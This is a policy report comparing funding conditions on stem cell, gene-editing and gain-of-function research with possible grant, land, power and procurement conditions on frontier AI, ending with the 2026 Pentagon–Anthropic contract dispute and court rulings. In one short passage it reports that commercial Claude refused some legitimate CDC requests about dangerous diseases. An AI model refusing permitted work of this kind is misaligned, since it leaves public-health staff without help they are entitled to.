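In *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues (2013) found that scientists with non-federal funding mostly did not turn to newer lines, which suggests that Bush's cut-off date was not a serious handicap. They recorded which lines scientists had used in 2,338 papers published by the end of 2011. California provided a natural test, because its stem cell institute existed partly to pay for work that NIH would not support. Of 185 papers the institute helped to fund, 171 used at least one line that the 2001 policy had approved, and 143 used no others.

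Schuldt and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of being first. A laboratory tends to start an experiment with cells it already has in the freezer or that other scientists have described thoroughly. Each new study of a popular line makes it better understood, and so more attractive to the next laboratory.

They built a simple model of this process. Every simulated study uses two lines. For each of the two, there is a 15% chance that the study introduces a new line. Otherwise it picks an existing one, and the more often earlier studies have used a line, the likelier it is to be picked:

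chance of picking a particular existing line = 0.85 × (its previous uses ÷ previous uses of all lines)

If only two lines existed in the simulation, and scientists had used one nine times and the other once, the popular line would have a 76.5% chance of being picked next, the other 8.5%, and a new line 15%. Small early leads therefore tend to grow. After 1,000 runs, the simulated patterns looked much like the real one, in which a few lines dominated. H9, which Thomson's group derived in 1998, appeared in 996 papers. By 2012 scientists knew of nearly 1,600 lines, but about 500 had never appeared in a paper and roughly 650 more had appeared in only one.

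The model has no term for government policy, and several facts suggest that policy was not the main cause. H9 and a line called I4 had the same status on Bush's list, yet I4 appeared in only eight papers. Countries with very different laws favoured similar lines. Löser and colleagues had earlier looked for signs that American policy spread to other countries through joint research, and found none. Scientists who borrowed reprogrammed cells, which no government restricted in this way, also mostly chose cells from the first few groups to make them.

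The results could also reflect the effect of federal approval. Every line on Bush's list was old by definition, so it is very hard to separate the effect of being early from the effect of being approved. From 2002, federal grants paid scientists to work with the approved lines. Under the model, those extra early uses would have kept attracting more users long after the policy ended. The model's good fit does not rule out this explanation, because Schuldt and colleagues chose the 15% figure to match the data. They accept that policy may have had some influence.

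The Californian figures suggest that the source of the money mattered to a minority of scientists. Of the 75 papers with no NIH support, 12 (16%) used only lines that Bush had not approved, compared with two (2%) of the 110 that also had NIH support. The gap does not show how many scientists changed their choice of cells to suit the funder, because those who wanted newer lines may not have applied to NIH.

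On both readings, the policy restricted research less than the number of excluded lines would suggest, because the most popular lines stayed available. A list that excluded H9 would have been far more disruptive. But the policy could still hold back a scientist who needed a line with a particular property. Gross describes University of Washington tests of 14 approved lines, which found that some were hard to grow and that the lines differed in which tissues they readily formed. Kerr needed large numbers of motor neurons, and an approved line that suited most other laboratories did not meet that need.

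A laboratory can copy and share a cell line but not a human egg, so the shortage of donated eggs that held up Harvard's cloning work was harder to get around than a shortage of cell lines.

### An approval that nobody can obtain

The FDA rider, the budget provision that blocks trials of gene-edited embryos, has a much stronger design. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, proposed it in 2015. According to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, its supporters wanted to fill a gap left by the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which covers only federal money.

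Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. The trial can normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. If Congress had merely forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing applications for trials involving edited embryos, it might have made those trials easier to start, because the 30 days would have passed with nobody allowed to object.

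The rider avoids that problem. The fiscal 2026 version, in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, bars the FDA from acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received" and cannot take effect. Even a company with unlimited private money therefore cannot legally start a trial. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal, according to Sargent, Sarata and Johnson (2017), in *CRISPR Gene Editing Research in Embryos Generates Scientific and Ethics Debate*.

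The government can enforce this without tracing any money, because every company needs the FDA's permission and a provision about the FDA's own budget keeps the agency from giving it to anyone. Such a provision costs almost nothing, but it works only because an earlier law had already made that permission compulsory. Congress could not have stopped Geron's laboratory work in the 1990s this way, since Geron needed no federal permission to derive stem cells.

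The rider is vulnerable because it expires every year, and in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its bill before the full committee put it back. It now depends on the same expiring stopgap law as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, though Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that legislators were planning another extension. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House's bill for fiscal 2027 repeats the rider.

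The rider's other weakness is that it applies only in the United States. Some embryo-editing companies have considered working abroad, as we would expect if the rider constrained them at home. It is impossible to say how many births the rider has prevented, because most doctors consider the technique unsafe and few would have tried it even without the rider.

### Conditions that cover a whole institution

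NIH has long used a broader condition for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Its guidelines, first issued in 1976, cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for any of it. A privately funded biologist at such an institution must follow the same rules as a colleague with a federal grant. Each institution must have a biosafety committee, and many experiments need its approval. If a project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend funding for that project and for the institution's other recombinant DNA projects.

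Researchers therefore cannot escape the restrictions by finding another funder. Going abroad did not help Martin Cline either. In 1980 Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene treatment on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH concluded that he had broken its rules, and he lost federal grants for other work.

As a funding condition, the NIH guidelines do not bind organisations that take no NIH money. Many companies have followed them voluntarily, and some local governments made them compulsory, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1977. But compliance has been fairly easy, because the guidelines let most experiments proceed once a committee has checked them. We cannot infer from universities' willingness to accept a safety committee in return for grants that they would give up a valuable line of research.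 If they did, the scientists involved might leave for a company.

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on dangerous gain-of-function research goes further than the 2014 pause. It tells agencies to end federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries that they judge to have inadequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy is ready. It also requires recipients of federal life-science grants and contracts to certify that they do not run, join or fund dangerous gain-of-function research abroad that breaks the order's rules. The wording covers work they pay for with their own money.

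Under the order, the government can treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, revoke current funding and bar the institution from federal life science grants for up to five years. A false certification may also make the institution liable for three times the government's losses. Much vaguer threats under the 2001 stem cell policy led people to label their pencils, so a university facing these penalties has good reason to police its own laboratories, and perhaps to stop borderline work that the order was not meant to forbid.

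Even this order cannot restrict a private laboratory that takes no federal money. It gave officials 180 days to write a plan for limiting and tracking dangerous research done without federal funding, and told them to propose new laws where existing powers were insufficient. The 2014 pause included no such instructions. To control privately funded work, the government would need something like the FDA's power over clinical trials.

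### What the Constitution allows

Under the First Amendment, the Supreme Court distinguishes conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government bar family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, though the organisations running those projects could still give that advice in a separate programme with other money. Federal appeals courts later upheld the separate-office rule for legal aid on similar grounds.

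The Court had rejected a broader condition in 1984. Congress had barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took federal grants. A station that got only 1% of its income from those grants could not use the other 99% to pay for an editorial, and the law gave it no separate outlet for airing one.

The 2013 case about AIDS funding, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, followed the same reasoning. Funded organisations had to adopt a policy against prostitution, and bookkeeping could not confine that policy to the funded programme, because an organisation cannot sincerely hold one belief when it spends federal money and the opposite belief when it doesn't. Setting up an affiliate would not have helped, since the organisation would have had to express its own view through a clearly separate body or look hypocritical. In 2020, however,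 the Court allowed the government to impose the same requirement on the groups' foreign affiliates.

A condition on experiments is probably easier to defend in court, because an experiment is mainly conduct rather than speech. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut off federal money to universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. It reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered the universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make admitting them a condition of funding. By that logic, if Congress can outlaw a dangerous experiment, it can also require a university to forgo the experiment in return for grants. A condition that stopped scientists from publishing or discussing their results would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The Court has not settled exactly where the limit lies.

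### Criminal penalties in Germany

Germany made the work itself a crime, even when it was privately funded. Its Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, banned deriving embryonic stem cells. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 limited imports to lines made before that year and set a penalty of up to three years in prison for importing or using embryonic stem cells without a permit.

The risk extended to work in other countries. Under German criminal law, someone in Germany who helps with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal there. Scientists worried that they might commit a crime by advising a foreign partner who used newer lines. Prosecutions seem to have been rare or non-existent, but few people want to risk one. Oliver Brüstle, the Bonn scientist who often thought of leaving, told Russo that collaborating with other countries was difficult and that the permit rules could be "suffocating".

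In 2008 the German parliament moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the penalties to cells inside Germany. Schuldt and colleagues found that by the end of 2011, only one of the newly available lines had appeared in more than one German paper. That fits their theory about early lines, but three years is a short time to obtain new cells, run experiments and publish.

Countries that restricted human embryonic stem cell research, such as Germany, published relatively little of it, but some German scientists still took part in deriving stem cell lines, the field's most contested work. Moon and Cho found that Germany's record on derivation papers in 1998–2008 was similar to that of Sweden, where derivation was legal, because Germans contributed through foreign collaborations. The number of papers was small, and the German partners may have done only the parts that were legal at home.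 Still, Germany's criminal ban did not keep its scientists out of derivation projects, even though it had some reach abroad.

### Comparing the features

A rule can be strong in one respect and fail because of another. Private donors could not fund a way around Germany's law, for example, but a partner in another country could still derive the cells. The evidence is also better for some features than for others.

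| Feature | The rule tends to bind when | Work tends to leak when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's share | One funder supplies most of the field's money | Customers, investors or donors already pay for much of it | Individual cases |
| Replacement money | Other money is scarce, slow or short-lived | Other funders can commit enough for several years | Individual cases, and faster recovery at leading universities |
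| Cost of separation | Researchers must duplicate expensive facilities | Bookkeeping is enough | Scientists' own accounts, with no national total |
| Legal uncertainty | Researchers must guess, and a mistake is costly | Officials settle doubtful cases in the researchers' favour | One survey and some interviews |
| Key input | The rule covers the version researchers most want, and they cannot copy it | A permitted version is good enough, or copies spread easily | A large count of papers that allows two readings |
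| Reach | The rule covers a whole institution, or a step that everyone must take | The rule covers only particular grants | Clear legal effects, but little measurement of behaviour |
| Borders | Penalties follow people who work or collaborate abroad | Another country allows the work and has the skills to do it | German publication records and companies' stated plans |

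## How much of frontier AI can a condition on US research grants reach?

Federal money made up roughly half the funding for human embryonic stem cell research after 2001, but frontier AI companies pay for training with revenue, loans and investors' money. A condition on research grants matters to them only if they want the grants.

### Who pays for AI research

The official count of federal AI spending is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress. For fiscal 2025 it estimates about $4.2 billion, made up of $2.36 billion for programmes devoted to AI and $1.83 billion for the AI part of other computing programmes.

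| Agency (fiscal 2025, $ million, rounded) | AI programmes | AI within other programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 289 | 976 | 1,265 |
| National Science Foundation | 549 | 341 | 890 |
| Department of War | 754 | 101 | 855 |
| Department of Energy | 481 | 165 | 646 |
| All others | 284 | 252 | 536 |

NIH comes first mainly because it works with large medical datasets. The tables have no row for the intelligence agencies, so the true total is probably higher. Definitions of AI spending also vary. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's 2025 AI spending at $769 million, including purchases of commercial AI tools.

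The White House requested only $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected many of that year's proposed science cuts, so actual spending was probably closer to the 2025 level. For fiscal 2027, the Energy Department requested $1.97 billion for AI, more than twice its 2026 amount. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of science outside medicine, requested $655 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The same request would cut the agency's regular budget by more than half.

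A lot of this money funds the use of AI in other sciences. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the largest such effort, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Its head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. Universities lead 168 of its first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build and run nuclear plants. Industry partners give the teams access to AI models, so many of them won't need to train a large model of their own.

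Private spending is far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of a year's federal AI research funding ($4.2 billion) in about two days. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter (Xinhua, November 2026), or $4.2 billion in a little over three days.

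These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because capital spending isn't research. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter total went to things other than its cloud business, and many of the new data centres will serve customers rather than train models. A fairer comparison is with the $50 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026, which is about twelve times the federal total.

If all $4.2 billion went into frontier training and OpenAI's compute were the only private spending, the government would supply just under 8% of the money. Both assumptions greatly overstate the government's share, so withdrawing every dollar would cut the field's funding by less than 8%.

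### A Dickey-Wicker Amendment for AI

Imagine that Congress copied the Dickey-Wicker wording and barred federal funds for training any AI model with more than 10^26 calculations, or for "research in which" anyone trains such a model. That is about the size of a recent frontier training run. The effects depend on some assumptions:

- Congress puts the rider in every bill that funds research. (The real rider is in only one.)
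- Officials and courts read it as they have read the original, so it covers training within a funded project but not research on a model that someone trained earlier.
- Anyone with both federal and private money can separate the two by bookkeeping.
- The rider covers research funding and leaves government contracts for AI products alone.

University scientists would hardly notice. A modern AI chip can do very roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second in training. A research group with 64 of them would need about 50 years to reach the limit:

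10^26 ÷ (64 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 seconds

The national laboratories might have to change their plans. In 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and start work on "self-improving" models. The department also wants $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, which would support three AI supercomputers, according to the American Institute of Physics. One of them, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At the same rate per chip, the whole machine could do 10^26 calculations in about 12 days.

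Under the rider, Argonne could not use federal money for that run. It could train a smaller model, pay for access to a company's model, or ask a company to pay for the training. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice, so lawyers would have to work out whose money paid for each run.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would keep training frontier models under such a condition. If one of them had a federal research grant, it would pay for its large training runs with other money. Keeping the funds separate would be easier than it was for stem cell scientists, who bought second microscopes for fear of an audit. Computing clusters usually record which project used which chips and for how long, so a company could run both kinds of work on the same machines and still show which funds paid for each.

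The rider would cause little leakage because little frontier training is federally funded. If Argonne gave up a model and a company trained a similar one as a result, the leakage rate would be close to 1, but only one model would have moved.

Congress could lower the limit to catch more projects. The group with 64 chips would reach a limit of 10^23 calculations in 18 days, so a rider with that limit would start to restrict ordinary university research. It still wouldn't restrict a company spending its own money.

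A broader reading of "research in which" would have a worse side effect. Opponents of the 1999 Rabb opinion argued that studying stem cells was part of the same research as destroying the embryo. Applied to AI, that reading would bar federally funded scientists from studying any model above the limit, even to find out whether it was dangerous. Companies would keep training such models, and fewer outsiders could examine them.

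Grants have helped frontier AI mainly by paying for ideas, and the rider would miss those too. In the 1980s, with support from the Air Force and NSF, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. AI companies now rely heavily on the technique, but the early experiments were so small that no limit on model size would have applied to them. To block work like this, a government would have to guess decades ahead which theories would matter.

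### Where grants do matter

The White House report describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". If agencies do choose projects that companies would not fund, a funding cut mostly removes research that nobody will replace.

Universities depend on this money most. NSF is the largest federal funder of their computer science research, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Grants also pay many doctoral students. In October 2026 the Energy Department added a graduate fellowship in AI for science and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

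By 2022 about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada were taking jobs in industry. A condition on doctoral funding could therefore eventually affect frontier companies by changing how many researchers they can hire and what those researchers know. But a doctorate takes five years or more, and companies can recruit abroad or train people themselves, so the effect would be slow and hard to predict.

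Public computing gives the government more immediate leverage. The National AI Research Resource, which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, lets academics use AI chips, data and models they could not afford. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). It reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and a new operations centre will cost $35 million over five years (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

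A scientist with no other way to run a large experiment would probably accept strict terms for access, such as a safety review or a duty to publish. If the terms were too strict, the most likely alternative would be free computing from a company, which might attach its own terms. Public investment isn't keeping up with the growing number of researchers who need advanced computing or the rising cost of the hardware, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*.

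A condition on research grants could also affect safety research and testing. Companies have good commercial reasons to test their own models, but less reason to pay outsiders who might publish something embarrassing. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, and to pay for 34 more staff. The increase would make a difference to outside testing, though the four big technology companies spend $27 million on capital projects roughly every 20 minutes.

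### The grant terminations of 2025

On 18 April 2025, NSF began ending grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities, especially those concerned with diversity or misinformation. By late May it had ended more than 1,600, and science education lost the most. NSF also said it would no longer fund research meant to combat misinformation if the results could be used to restrict lawful speech, which could rule out some work on detecting AI-generated fakes.

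At the end of July NSF suspended about 300 more grants, worth $108 million, at the University of California, Los Angeles. The government accused the university of tolerating antisemitism and of considering race in admissions, which had nothing to do with the quality of the research. The suspension cut off funding to the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, which runs programmes on the mathematics of machine learning, and the institute appealed to donors for emergency money. A federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants within two weeks.

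Nobody appears to have traced what became of the AI projects among the terminated grants. The White House tables show NSF spending $550 million on dedicated AI programmes in 2024 and $549 million in 2025, but the 2025 figure is an estimate based on what Congress appropriated, so it would not reflect grants that NSF later cancelled. The agency did protect some AI research. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for a group of national AI institutes, with Capital One and Intel contributing.

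Replacement money seems to have been scarce, at least in education research. The Spencer Foundation and other charities offered some scholars who had lost NSF grants up to $25,000 each, but the original awards were often several hundred thousand dollars. A grant of $25,000 may have kept a graduate student employed for a few months. AI researchers had better prospects because companies wanted to hire them, but a scientist who joins a company may have to drop the project the grant supported.

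The UCLA case shows how much pressure the government can put on a university by threatening all its grants at once, but the government has no such leverage over a frontier AI company.

### The CHIPS Act's ten-year condition

A company will accept a condition on everything it does if the payment is large enough. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chip makers $39 billion to build and equip factories in the United States. In return, a recipient must agree not to significantly expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, even with its own money.

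The Commerce Department's 2023 rules generally prohibit recipients from increasing an existing factory's capacity by 5% or more, with looser terms for older kinds of chip. Recipients also may not do joint research with certain foreign organisations on sensitive technologies. If a company breaks the agreement, the government can reclaim the whole award. A separate tax credit, now worth 35% of the cost of a qualifying factory, carries a similar ten-year condition, so a chip maker that turned down the grant to stay free to expand in China would still risk losing the credit.

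TSMC and Samsung, which both had factories in China, signed for awards of about $6.6 billion and $4.7 billion. South Korea's government had asked for a limit of 10% but did not get it. We can't tell how much Chinese expansion the condition prevented, because US export controls were already restricting the equipment that advanced factories there could buy.

The government can change the terms later. In August 2025 it converted most of Intel's remaining support into a stake of about 10% in the company, dropping many of the original requirements but keeping the limits on expansion in certain countries.

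Congress could attach a similar condition to AI research grants, barring any organisation that accepts one from training models above a set size in any of its work. Universities would accept, since few could do without federal money and almost none train models that large. A frontier developer would refuse, because a $10 million grant is only 0.02% of a $50 billion compute budget and its business depends on training frontier models. To reach such a company, the condition would have to be attached to a benefit the company values in billions of dollars.

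### Federal land, loans and power

AI developers want land, cheap credit and electricity much more than they want research grants, and the government can offer some of each. President Biden tried attaching conditions in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. Tenants would have had to pay the full cost, supply enough new clean power to match their needs, meet security standards and buy a share of their chips from American factories, but these conditions did not limit what models they could train.

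President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built under it. His replacement order offers federal land, loans and other support to large data centre projects, including those that commit at least $500 million, and places no conditions on the AI models. The Energy Department has picked four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

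A lease could carry a stricter condition, such as a safety evaluation before any large training run on the site. It could even cover the tenant's training elsewhere, though a condition that restricted what the company could say or its models could output would invite a constitutional challenge. But companies can build on private land, as most already do, so they would accept the condition only if the federal site saved them enough time or money. If the tenant were a property developer renting space to an AI company, the lease would have to require the developer to pass the condition on.

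Conditions on federal loans can also fail to reach AI developers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years, but it isn't the borrower. To influence Microsoft's AI work, the department would have needed Constellation to write a condition into the power contract, and Microsoft could have looked for electricity elsewhere.

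The federal government has the most leverage where it sells the electricity itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, supplies most of Tennessee, and its board must approve any new customer that needs more than 100 megawatts. In November 2024 the board approved 150 megawatts for xAI's data centre in Memphis, and xAI agreed to cut its use when the grid was under strain. A federal supplier has therefore already attached a condition to an AI company's electricity, though the condition concerned the grid and not the models.

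xAI had also brought in its own gas turbines while it waited for a larger connection, so even in Memphis it was not wholly dependent on the utility. A company still choosing a site could avoid the authority's terms by building in another state. One that had already filled a building with chips would find it much harder to leave.

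## Can government purchasing change how frontier models are built?

Federal agencies also buy AI products, and a company that would never apply for a research grant may still want the government as a customer. Whether conditions on those purchases change a frontier model depends mainly on how much of the developer's business they cover and whether the developer can meet them with a separate version of the model.

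### How a purchasing rule works

The narrowest purchasing rule is a term in a single contract, which covers only what the government is paying for. For example, an agency might buy a chatbot on condition that the developer doesn't train on the agency's documents, but the developer could still train on everyone else's.

A product standard sets out what a product must do before any agency can buy it. It is also a condition on government spending, because the developer can sell something different to other customers. But maintaining two products costs money, so a developer may bring its ordinary product up to the standard and sell that to everyone.

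An agency can also exclude a supplier. If the agency objects to something the company does in the rest of its business, exclusion works as a condition on the recipient, since the company has to change its general conduct to sell to the government again. The company can still avoid the condition by giving up its government sales.

A supplier can't escape that way if the government also makes its contractors drop it. Congress did this to the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in 2018. It barred agencies from contracting with any company that relies on their equipment in an important part of its systems, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. The supplier then loses private customers as well as government ones.

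### The federal rules in December 2026

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", created a product standard by allowing agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must be truth-seeking, which means it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

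The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and buy, turned the order into instructions for contracting staff. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. The vendor must supply at least:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
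- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased answers.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests or any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It should generally avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and Trump's order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

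A developer could probably meet most of these terms without retraining a model, because the leading companies already publish much of this material and OMB set no pass mark for neutrality. The rules exempt AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. They also exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to those systems where practicable. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

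An earlier OMB memo, from April 2025, bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Departments then write such rules into their own procedures, as the Department of Energy (2026) did for the neutrality terms in May.

The most demanding term comes from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, proposed a similar licence for civilian purchases. Such terms have the opposite effect to a safety rule, because they stop a developer from limiting what the government does with its model.

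### Separate versions for the government

Companies have mostly met the government's needs with separate versions of their models. The clearest account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. National security agencies have used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025. The ordinary Claude has automatic safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's terms of use also allowed work that the ordinary terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations.

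The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 shows why an agency might want its own version of a model. The commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like attempts at misuse. Anthropic worked with the agency to give it suitable access without having to loosen the model for everyone.

OpenAI, Google and xAI also sell government editions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the military's early use of frontier models tuned for its purposes.

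Government editions of a model resemble the duplicate laboratories that some stem cell scientists built, but they are relatively cheap because the developer can adjust a copy of a general model after the expensive part of training is done. A rule about how a model answers questions may therefore never affect the version the public uses. A rule about the shared stage of training would be harder to confine to the government edition. For example, if agencies could buy only models whose developers had passed a safety review before the main training run, the review would cover the commercial version too.

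The order on "woke AI" may have influenced general models somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after Trump signed it. But both had already been working on the problem and had commercial reasons to avoid seeming partisan.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic is the most direct test so far of whether a buyer can make a frontier developer change its policies. In July 2025 the department agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

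That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully might not prevent them. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

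The department thought the military should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. Officials also feared that a model might fail them during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected the department to ask for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company did not object to that use.

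On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be calling Claude a danger while insisting that it needed it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, one from 2010 and a broader one from 2018. Such a designation lets an agency keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor.

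### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases because each law has its own route for judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Lin suspended all three on 26 March and found them unlawful on 27 August. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. Lin found that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description.

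Lin also found little evidence of a technical threat. Once the department has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot watch it, alter it or switch it off, and the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models and said the problem was trust. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

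The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the opinion, explains the difference. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever their motive. Anthropic may be unable to access an installed model, but it shapes every new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The majority also thought the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

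Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deception and does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and becoming a national security threat.

Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier if one refused its terms. The question was whether it could also take action against the supplier that refused. Under the majority's reading it can, which makes purchasing a stronger tool than the size of the contracts suggests.

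On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings before.

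The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. The government had admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### What the dispute changed

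Replacing Claude took the department longer than planned because so many systems relied on it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August.

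OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater". The department may not have gotten everything from OpenAI that it demanded from Anthropic, but it found several suppliers whose terms it could accept. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the department has since used their models for anything Anthropic would have refused.

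Anthropic kept its two limits and has not said that it changed how it trains Claude, but it did lose customers. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members were ending contracts and redesigning products.

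Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But its revenue kept growing, from an annual rate of about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April. Anthropic could still have lost billions if its revenue would otherwise have grown faster. The growth also does not show that the company could have comfortably withstood the full set of measures, because Lin suspended the broadest of them, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, after a month.

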